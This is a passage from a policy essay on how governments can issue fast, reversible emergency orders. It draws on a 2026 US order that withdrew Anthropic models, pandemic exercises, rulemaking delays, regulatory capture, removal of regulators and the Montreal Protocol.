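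The scope of the order is harder to defend. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but his order covered nationals of every foreign country. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed that provision's interagency and public notice process. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of frontier models.

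Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled. The government withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any court had settled these questions.

### How the order ended

The letter of 12 June set no expiry date and, as far as anyone has reported, no criteria Anthropic could meet to get the controls lifted. The four House members asked what the criteria were and who would apply them. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend to negotiate, but the talks stalled within days.

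On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than a hundred companies and some government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Restoring Mythos first was odd if the jailbreak was the main concern, since Fable had stronger safeguards, but it makes sense if the government cared mostly about who the users were.

By then Anthropic had been working with officials on a new filter. The company says the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and work with the government on protocols for future models, and that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the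 controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to some new models and computing power for tests.

The government took less than two days to get from Jassy's warning to a worldwide withdrawal, and 18 days to end it. The impressive speed of the withdrawal was possible because the department already had, or at least claimed, the authority to order it. If the danger was as serious as Sacks described, that speed could have mattered a great deal. But the department has published no estimate of the danger, so outsiders can't check whether the order passed anything like the *C*/*L* test.

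The uncertainty harmed other people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. They had their own interest in getting the models back, but a hospital or bank using Mythos to find weaknesses did lose it for two weeks or more. The order may also discourage the kind of warning that led to it. Engineers at Amazon joked that their company had "snitched", and the next company to find a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell an official.

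Other developers had to guess what would prompt a similar letter to them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Mayer Brown writes that OpenAI did so at the government's request. In July a congressman asked Kessler how he could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". A threat of this kind can work quite well for the government, but it also gives an official a great deal of influence over a company without a written rule that the company could read, follow or challenge.

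The bureau can publish rules quickly when it wants to. On 15 November it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect four days later, and it invited comments for 60 days after that (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Writing the rule doubtless took much longer than four days, but the same procedure would suit an emergency standard for models, because everyone could see the standard at once and criticise it afterwards. The November rule covers chips and sets no such standard. It also removed the one listed control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Developers in December 2026 therefore know little more than Anthropic did in June about when the government might order a model off the market.

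### Rehearsing for a pandemic

A rehearsal in May would probably have revealed that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Silicon Valley Bank similarly had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency facility, and on its last afternoon it struggled to move the necessary collateral in time. Rehearsals can reveal problems like these, but somebody then has to fix them, and often nobody does.

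In Exercise Cygnus, held in Britain from 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people from ministries, the health service and local emergency groups acted out an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The official report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. One concern was that care homes and home-care services might be unable to look after patients whom hospitals needed to discharge.

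The public inquiry into COVID-19 heard in 2023 that the government had completed work on only eight of the report's 22 lessons by the time they were needed. Many of the officials responsible had moved to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, so before the pandemic hardly anyone outside government could ask whether it had acted on the lessons.

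Officials did finish drafting a bill of emergency powers for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the Act on 25 March 2020, six days after the government introduced it. Most of the Act's temporary powers would end after two years under a *sunset clause*, and members of parliament could vote every six months to end them sooner.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, tourists returning from China brought home a new influenza virus that killed 586,000 Americans. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals took part. According to the draft report that October, officials disagreed about which department was in charge, states did not know where to send requests for equipment, manufacturers could not make enough masks and medicines, and the health department lacked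 the clear legal authority and the money to lead the response.

The first American case of COVID-19 was confirmed on 20 January 2020, 157 days after the main exercise ended. No government could have rebuilt its mask industry in that time, but it might have decided who was in charge. In March the administration moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, while states were bidding against one another for masks and ventilators. The British government had less excuse because it had more than three years to prepare after Cygnus.

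Both exercises also prepared people for influenza. Cygnus began in the seventh week of the imagined outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, so nobody practised trying to stop it. Emergency orders are meant for early decisions, so an exercise should start with the first ambiguous report.

In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to practice sharing information about an AI security incident, in what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on such an incident. Withdrawing a widely used model would need a different kind of rehearsal, in which the developer's engineers move real customers to an older model for an hour and see what breaks.

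### A checklist for a fast, reversible order

The time limits below are suggestions, and a body should adjust them after it has tried them in an exercise.

1. Before any emergency, get a written legal opinion on each type of order the body might issue. If the lawyers have to stretch an old word to cover the product, ask the legislature for a clearer power.
2. Publish the kinds of danger that justify an order and the strength of evidence needed. Secret details can go in an annex that the company and a court may read.
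3. Name the official who signs and at least two deputies. Require a second official who did not prepare the case to confirm the order within 72 hours, or it lapses.
4. Keep drafts of several sizes: an order to block one function, to stop new customers, to serve only verified users, or to withdraw the product completely. Ask each company in advance which of these it can carry out, and how fast.
5. Before signing, check whether products already on sale can do the same harm. If they can, either cover them too or explain why stopping one product will help.
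6. Decide what users will have instead. A developer can often switch them to an older model, and hospitals or security teams may need an exemption.
7. Put the danger, the evidence and an expiry date in the order itself. Fourteen days is long enough for many technical tests, and any extension should need new findings.
8. State what the company must do to have the order lifted and who will test the repair. If the body does not finish the test within five working days, a more senior official should have to lift the order or sign reasons for keeping it.
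9. Offer the company a hearing within a week, before someone who did not sign the order, and tell it how to go to court.
10. Settle who bears the loss. A company that sold a dangerous product should normally bear its own, but the body could pay a limited sum if it ignored evidence that there was no danger. Protect anyone who reports a flaw in good faith.
11. Within 30 days of the end, publish what happened and how long each step took. Give every lesson an owner and a date, report unfinished ones to the legislature, and run the next exercise on those first.

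## Keeping a body independent and answerable without stopping it

An official who can halt a product within hours can also halt the wrong product, or leave a dangerous one on sale because its maker has friends in government. Someone must therefore be able to check her decisions. But every check takes time, and a public body's opponents can use most checks to stop it from acting at all.

### What each check costs in time

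Public consultation on a draft rule usually lasts 30 to 60 days in the United States. This is a small part of the time it takes to make a rule, because officials must first justify the draft and later respond to the comments.

*Court review* usually happens after a decision. A court struck down the EPA's 1989 asbestos ban 27 months after the agency issued it. The prospect of a lawsuit also slows an agency before it decides, since its lawyers want evidence against every objection a judge might accept.

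*Legislative oversight* includes hearings, budget votes and, in the United States, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majorities if the president signs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace-safety standards, spent more than eight years on a rule against injuries from repetitive and heavy work. It published the rule in November 2000, and Congress cancelled it four months later. The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that nearly 50 of OSHA's standards staff had worked on the rule, when a new standard typically gets five, and that other standards lost priority. The 1996 law also stops OSHA from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

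An *inspector general* is an auditor inside a department who investigates waste and misconduct and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can't block a decision, so they cause little delay, but their findings may arrive late. The review of how the FAA grounded the 737 MAX appeared four years after the grounding. Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one evening, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

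The risk of a sunset clause comes at the renewal date, when a programme's legal authority can lapse. Since 2007 the Department of Homeland Security had inspected security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Inspectors had to stop checking about 3,200 plants.

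### Seven years and nine months for a safety standard

GAO examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, counted from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years.

Before OSHA can propose a standard, it needs a lot of evidence to show that workers face a significant risk and that each affected industry can carry out and afford the remedy. Its staff visit workplaces to gather this evidence, but they generally need the employer's permission. An industry survey takes at least a year to design and clear with the White House budget office, and officials estimated that consulting a panel of small businesses, which is compulsory, adds about eight months. If a company sues, OSHA must have "substantial evidence" for the standard, which is a stricter test than most other agencies face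 and the one the asbestos ban failed.

Politics also slows OSHA down. Its political heads typically serve about three years, and each new one tends to change the priorities. Developing an average standard takes longer than two heads' tenures combined. A GAO official quoted in EHS Today's *GAO Chief* said that in some cases her office could not tell why OSHA took so long.

Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took about 55 months on average, which implies roughly 100 months for the other 49. The timetables probably helped, but Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

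Such delays can be deadly. In 1997, OSHA began work on a standard for silica dust, which scars the lungs and causes cancer. It issued the standard in 2016, estimating that the rule would eventually prevent more than 600 deaths a year.

OSHA is unusually slow, however. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that auditors found its rulemaking takes about 50 percent longer than the EPA's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's.

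### Evidence that most rules still get through

Legal scholars use *ossification* for the claim that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the 1970s that agencies can barely make rules any more. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this claim against the rules that the US Interior Department proposed for public comment from 1950 to 1990. The department's yearly output rose by more than 50 percent after 1975, and the share of proposals it completed barely changed, from nearly 89 percent to nearly 88 percent. Each bureau's output seemed to follow its budget and the attention it got from Congress.

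Other studies have found similar results. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements may even speed up a rule at first, though the effect may fade or reverse as the proposal ages. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found that state agencies also appear to issue plenty of rules. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

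The law professor Richard Pierce disagrees in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, replying that a "veritable army" of people who know particular agencies well regard ossification as a serious problem. Much of the Interior Department's growth also came from decisions to protect particular species under a 1973 law, and adding a plant to a list is much easier than imposing a billion dollars of costs on an industry that will sue. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they can't count the rules agencies never dared to propose, and that the strongest sign of decline they found was in speed.

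The two sides also measure delay from different starting points. Yackee and Yackee measure from the published proposal to the final rule. At OSHA that stage took 39 of the 93 months, so their method would miss the other 54. Both findings can therefore be right. Routine rules get through without much trouble, while a costly, contested rule that depends on difficult science can take a decade. A body that regulates a dangerous technology will probably make both kinds, but its most important rules will tend to be costly and contested.

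### Safeguards that harden into barriers

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argued that American lawyers respond to almost any government failure by adding a procedure, and seldom weigh the drawbacks. Defenders of procedure say it makes agencies legitimate and protects them from industry. Bagley thought people also judge an agency by whether it does its job, and that organised industries are usually the best at exploiting an added procedure.

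In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024), Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, describes how optional precautions can become mandatory inside government. Her example is a federal computer security law that offers some 300 precautions, from which a software team is supposed to choose the relevant ones. In practice, teams routinely have to carry out all 300, because several layers of managers must approve each launch, most of them can't judge which precautions matter, and none will get into trouble for demanding too many. The work can add months or years and leaves less time for testing, so the software may end up less secure.

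Pahlka expects the same to happen to safeguards on the government's own use of AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for ways to opt out and appeal. A literal reading might have let people forbid the Postal Service from reading handwritten addresses by machine, as it has done since the 1960s. She also cites a GAO estimate, based on only 16 rules, that making a rule through public comment takes four years on average, by which time the AI system in question would be long out of date.

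Pahlka's stories are about government software and hiring, and they don't show how often safeguards become rigid in this way. But the mechanism is plausible wherever many people must approve a decision and nobody gets credit for using judgment. Her main remedy is to employ more people who understand the technology. She expects loosening the rules to help less, because nervous officials will interpret even loose rules strictly.

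### Whom procedure protects

Defenders of procedure reply that a large company can usually get a meeting with a minister, while most people depend on a legal right to be heard. In the 1960s, New York officials could cut off a family's welfare payments before holding a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing first, because a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited.

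Michigan showed what can happen without such protection. From 2013 to 2015, a state computer system accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, often without any official checking the case. The state took money from their wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated accusations and found 93 percent were wrong. Requiring an official to check each case would have slowed the system, but in this case the delay would have been worth it.

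Open consultation protects people without influence much less than individual hearings do. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 percent. Before the EPA published its drafts, industry had about 170 times as many recorded contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Bagley therefore seems right about consultation, but his critics have a better case on individual hearings. An agency that wants to hear from people without lobbyists has to contact them directly.

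### Promoting and policing the same industry

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for information, their next job or, where fees fund the regulator, their budget.

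People often allege capture with little proof. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss asked anyone alleging it to provide a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry worked for that result.

Congress sometimes creates the conflict itself. A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. The commission issued interim standards and in January 1972 opened hearings on them, which took 125 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. Engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the standards. By then the public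 had trouble telling whether the commission was defending its scientific judgment or protecting the nuclear industry.

When a legislature separates an agency's mandates, the staff may take years to change their habits. In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency. But the NRC inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff, and in 1979 the inquiry into Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude survived.

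The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced offshore safety. In September 2008 the department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's Denver offices had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. Two of them together had accepted gifts at least 135 times.

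On 20 April 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil leaked from the well for 87 days. The interior secretary ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service 29 days after the explosion. By October 2011 separate bodies were handling its work on leases, safety and revenue.

The Denver office that took the gifts sold oil and gas and did not inspect rigs. The history of one safety rule is closer to the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. In 1991 the service invited comments on requiring companies to keep formal safety management plans. The industry preferred a voluntary scheme, and the requirement became final only in October 2010, six months after the explosion. The service also had only about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, though that may just mean it was short of money.

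The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a milder conflict of this kind because it examines companies' models while representing their interests abroad. It now reports informally to the White House as well.

### Dismissal at the president's will

Separating a regulator from its industry does not protect it from politicians. For decades, American commissioners had some protection because the president could dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

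The Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to him, and he must answer to the voters. The Senate may reject his nominees, but neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". The majority also doubted that independent commissions are really independent, since commissions free from the president's control often become more obedient to Congress.

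Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes her prediction that "chaos will follow".

The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name as executive power, and a regulator without any of these powers can do little more than advise. The Court did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss more junior officials, but the law professor Gillian Metzger told the Inquirer that the ruling's language could give him direct control over nearly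 all federal employees.

The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor Trump had tried to fire, keep her job while her lawsuit continues. The vote was five to four, according to Texas Standard. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case.

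Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to separate regulating nuclear safety from promoting nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered faster reactor licensing as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity, and the next month he dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The remaining commissioners may agree with the president for good reasons, but outsiders can no longer assume that they would feel free to disagree.

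A commission still has several members who debate and vote, and the Senate must still confirm them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum, or more than a simple majority, so that the president's party could not act alone. It warns that such rules could make an agency slower or unable to act, as has happened to the Federal Election Commission. A president could now deliberately stop such an agency from acting by dismissing the minority party's members.

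Duties to publish are legally safer. A statute could require the staff's findings to go to Congress within a week, and require the head of the body to sign a public explanation for overriding them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure that Congress sets for agencies. Procedure has therefore become a more valuable source of independence, despite its other drawbacks. Members of a body that only investigates and publishes may even keep their protection from dismissal, since the Court left room for agencies with no executive power. This is uncertain, and Trump removed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board in May 2025. These US constitutional limits don't bind other countries, which can still protect their regulators by ordinary statute.

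### A name, a date, a number and a stop

A statute may promise independence and oversight that nobody ever exercises. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a test for telling whether control over advanced AI is real. They ask who inside an organisation can stop a system, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A proper answer has to contain four things:

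- the name of a person with the authority to decide
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or tested while independent observers watched, or an honest statement that neither has happened

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but note that neither company has said which outsider could stop anything. They want a supervisor with the power to order a halt, paid from a fund that all the companies contribute to. To judge whether such a supervisor is independent, they ask who can dismiss it and who pays its pension. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss most American regulators. A supervisor working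 under a private contract would avoid that problem, but Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a company could withdraw from the contract.

The test is also useful for public bodies. OSHA can issue emergency standards, but courts blocked or struck down all or part of five of the nine it issued from 1971 to 1983. It then issued none until 2021, and the Supreme Court blocked the larger of its two COVID-19 standards in January 2022. The agency that protects miners has a similarly worded power. It issued five emergency standards from 1987 to 2012, and by 2012 nobody had challenged them in court. Of the two agencies, only this one could confidently say that its power worked.

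Passing the test doesn't make a decision wise. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had a named signatory, a date and a stop that clearly worked, but the government published no figures to justify it. Officials can also inflate the count of changed decisions by submitting drafts with obvious faults. Publishing the name of an official who said no shows an angry president whom to fire. For a similar reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the names of internal critics confidential and publish only the name of the person who made the decision.

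Their paper is a preprint, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. It also lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervisors, but only as "principles, not proof". Nobody has yet shown that organisations which pass the test have fewer accidents.

### Checks before a decision and checks after it

Whether a check should come before or after a decision depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the decision. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

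| Check | Suits these decisions beforehand | Suits these decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | General rules, definitions, and the criteria for emergency orders | An urgent rule already in force, with comments for 60 days |
| Court review | Permanent or destructive steps, such as revoking a licence or deleting a model | Temporary halts, fines and general rules |
| Legislative oversight | New powers, budgets and senior appointments | Each use of an emergency power |
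| Inspector general | Readiness, such as whether deputies exist and exercises took place | Conflicts of interest, and how officials handled a warning |
| Sunset clause | An expiry date in each emergency order | Renewal of an unusual power, with a record of how officials used it |

The hypothetical body that already holds its legal authority needs 120 days to act. If it had to consult the public for 60 days before each order, it would need 180. Consulting for 60 days after the order instead would not delay it, and the company could still get a bad order corrected. The company might lose two months of sales in the meantime, so it should also be able to get a quick hearing.

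Permission can be harder to undo than a ban. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so a decision to allow publication deserves at least as much checking beforehand as a decision to delay it. Legal systems tend to check delays more closely, because a company that loses from a delay can sue, while the people a release might harm usually don't yet know they will be affected.

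A sunset clause should normally apply to a power rather than to the body itself, because a team that disperses is slow to rebuild. The statute could also extend an expiring power once, for 90 days, if the legislature has not voted, so that one senator's objection would not be enough to stop inspections.

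## Acting together across borders

A regulator's authority usually ends at its country's border. The US Commerce Department could get Anthropic to withdraw a model worldwide, but it couldn't have gotten a Chinese company to do the same. Governments need each other's help to control a danger from abroad, and they generally act more slowly together than alone.

International agreement is difficult partly because a treaty binds only the countries that accept it, and when talks run by consensus, any government can block a deal. Governments also want to verify that others are keeping their promises, but few welcome foreign inspectors. The same rule can also burden one country far more than another.

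A fourth obstacle is free riding, which means leaving others to pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose ten countries can each adopt a control that costs the adopting country 4 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. If all of them adopt it, each pays 4 and gains 10. But a country that stays out saves 4 and loses only 1, so it is better off whatever the others do.

Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose every country in the agreement restricts trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.7 from each restriction. Once five countries are in, an outsider loses 3.5 in trade plus 1 from its own missing control. The total of 4.5 is more than it would lose by joining, so it joins. With only two countries in, it loses 2.4 and stays out. No country wants to go first, so it helps if the agreement takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol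 of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has both trade restrictions and a ratification threshold.

### From the ozone hole to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which promised cooperation on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone layer above their station was about two-thirds as thick in spring as it had once been.

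| Date | Event | Days after the ozone-hole paper |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the paper | 0 |
| 16 September 1987 | 24 countries and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol | 853 |
| 1 January 1989 | The protocol enters into force | 1,326 |
| 7 March 1991 | The first tightening takes effect | 2,121 |
| 1 January 1996 | Industrialised countries must have stopped nearly all production and use of CFCs | 3,882 |

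This was quick for a treaty, but if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 120 days for 1,326 days, it would grow about two-thousandfold. The trend may not last that long, but an AI treaty negotiated at the same speed would probably have to govern systems its drafters had never seen.

The ozone negotiators had a milder version of this problem. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that they left the ozone hole out of their deliberations because nobody had yet proved what caused it. The first version of the treaty was accordingly modest. It froze the use of CFCs and then halved it by 1998, and it needed ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Two weeks after the signing, research flights over Antarctica produced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs caused the hole.

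### Tightening the limits without new ratification

The treaty's most useful feature for a fast-moving danger is its *adjustment* procedure. Any party can propose a stricter limit or an earlier deadline for a chemical already on the treaty's list, and the other parties must see the text six months before they meet. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrialised ones. The change then binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. No parliament has to ratify it. A country that can't accept the change has to leave the treaty, which takes a year's notice.

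Adding a new chemical to the list requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustment, which replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect after 251 days, while the amendment, which added more chemicals, took effect after 773 days. In 1992 the parties used another adjustment to bring the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

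In practice the parties have settled adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote presumably makes a lone objector more willing to compromise. Governments probably accepted the procedure because its scope is narrow. They knew which chemicals a majority could restrict, and it could change little except amounts and dates. Domestic law may also limit such arrangements. In 2006 a US appeals court held that the parties' separate decisions on exemptions for one pesticide were not enforceable law in US courts.

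The parties must review their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes engineers from companies that use the chemicals or sell replacements. These engineers have commercial interests, but they also know whether a substitute works in a factory. The panels report to a meeting that can change the limits, so the parties have a regular occasion to turn new evidence into binding rules.

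The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage free riding. From 1990, its parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and importing some products containing CFCs from them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives these restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's nearly universal membership.

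Developing countries had contributed little to the damage to the ozone layer, and the original Montreal Protocol gave those that used few CFCs an extra ten years to comply. China and India still wouldn't join without money to pay for the switch away from CFCs. In 1990 the parties set up a fund of $160 million for three years, to rise to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's committee has seven members from industrialised countries and seven from developing ones, and a decision needs a majority of each group.

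### Few producers and something else to sell

Some of this success depended on the chemicals. About a quarter of the world's CFCs came from one company, DuPont, and most of the rest came from a few other large firms, so governments could find the producers and count what they made. DuPont could also expect to sell the replacements. Electronics companies found they could clean many circuit boards without CFCs, sometimes with little more than water.

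The Montreal Protocol was a very good bargain for the United States. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained nearly $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. A country has much less reason to free ride when it can gain so much by acting alone. Estimates over such a long period are rough, but even a large error would not reverse the result.

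Progress was slower where substitutes were poor. Industrialised countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, in 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate alternative, and that year the United States won exemptions for more than a third of its earlier use.

Verification was easier for CFCs than for most technologies because they escape into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one CFC had risen since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. The next year other researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. By then China had begun a crackdown, and emissions fell. It still took about six years to detect the rise and another year to locate much of it.

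The most advanced AI models and the chips they run on also come from a few companies, so an agreement could begin with a handful of countries. But a developer that gives up a dangerous model may have nothing equally profitable to sell in its place. Copies of a model's weights also can't be traced by sampling the air, as emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals can. The adjustment procedure is probably the easiest part of the Montreal Protocol to borrow, since it mainly requires governments to agree on a list and on who may change the numbers.

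### Declaring a health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) can raise an alarm without negotiating a treaty each time because its members gave its director-general that power in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general decides whether an outbreak is a *public health emergency of international concern*. The director-general must consult a committee of outside experts and the country concerned, but doesn't need either to agree. The resulting advice to governments expires after three months unless the WHO renews it, and governments are free to ignore it.

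This arrangement can still be slow. The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. In June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that in early June WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency but worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The expert committee first met on 6 August, and Margaret Chan, the director-general, declared an emergency two days later, 138 days after the first announcement. Nearly 1,000 people had died by then, and more than 11,000 died in the whole epidemic.

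Chan could have called the committee months earlier, so the delay wasn't caused by a veto point. The officials' fear was reasonable, because other governments often close their borders to a country with a declared emergency, which gives countries a reason to hide outbreaks. But an independent panel reviewing the WHO's response found the delay unjustifiable.

With COVID-19 the committee met much sooner. On 22 January 2020 its members split almost evenly over whether to advise declaring an emergency, and they were still divided when they met again the next day. Several thought it was too early, given that there was no intermediate level of alert. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, did not declare an emergency. The committee met again on 30 January and advised him to declare one, which he did that day. Confirmed cases worldwide had risen from 581 to 7,818 in the week between, partly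 because China was testing more people.

An independent panel concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It also found that many governments did little for most of February, after he had declared it. Declaring it on 22 January would have gained eight days at most, while the governments that waited lost several weeks. In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease then spreading in dozens of countries, even though nine of his committee's 15 members opposed it.

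Amended regulations came into force on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*, for an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or may soon do so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt economies. Each country must name an authority to carry out the regulations, and a new committee of member states will review how well countries do so. The amendments also create a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for preparation. But governments discussed and did not adopt an intermediate alert below the existing emergency, which would have met the objection from January 2020. The director-general still can't make a country follow the WHO's advice.

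The amendments took effect in a way closer to the Montreal procedure. They bound every member that did not reject them within ten months, so a government that did nothing had consented. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left the WHO six months later. Such a default rule speeds up slow or inattentive governments but has little effect on one determined to refuse.

### Nine months to empty Syria's arsenal

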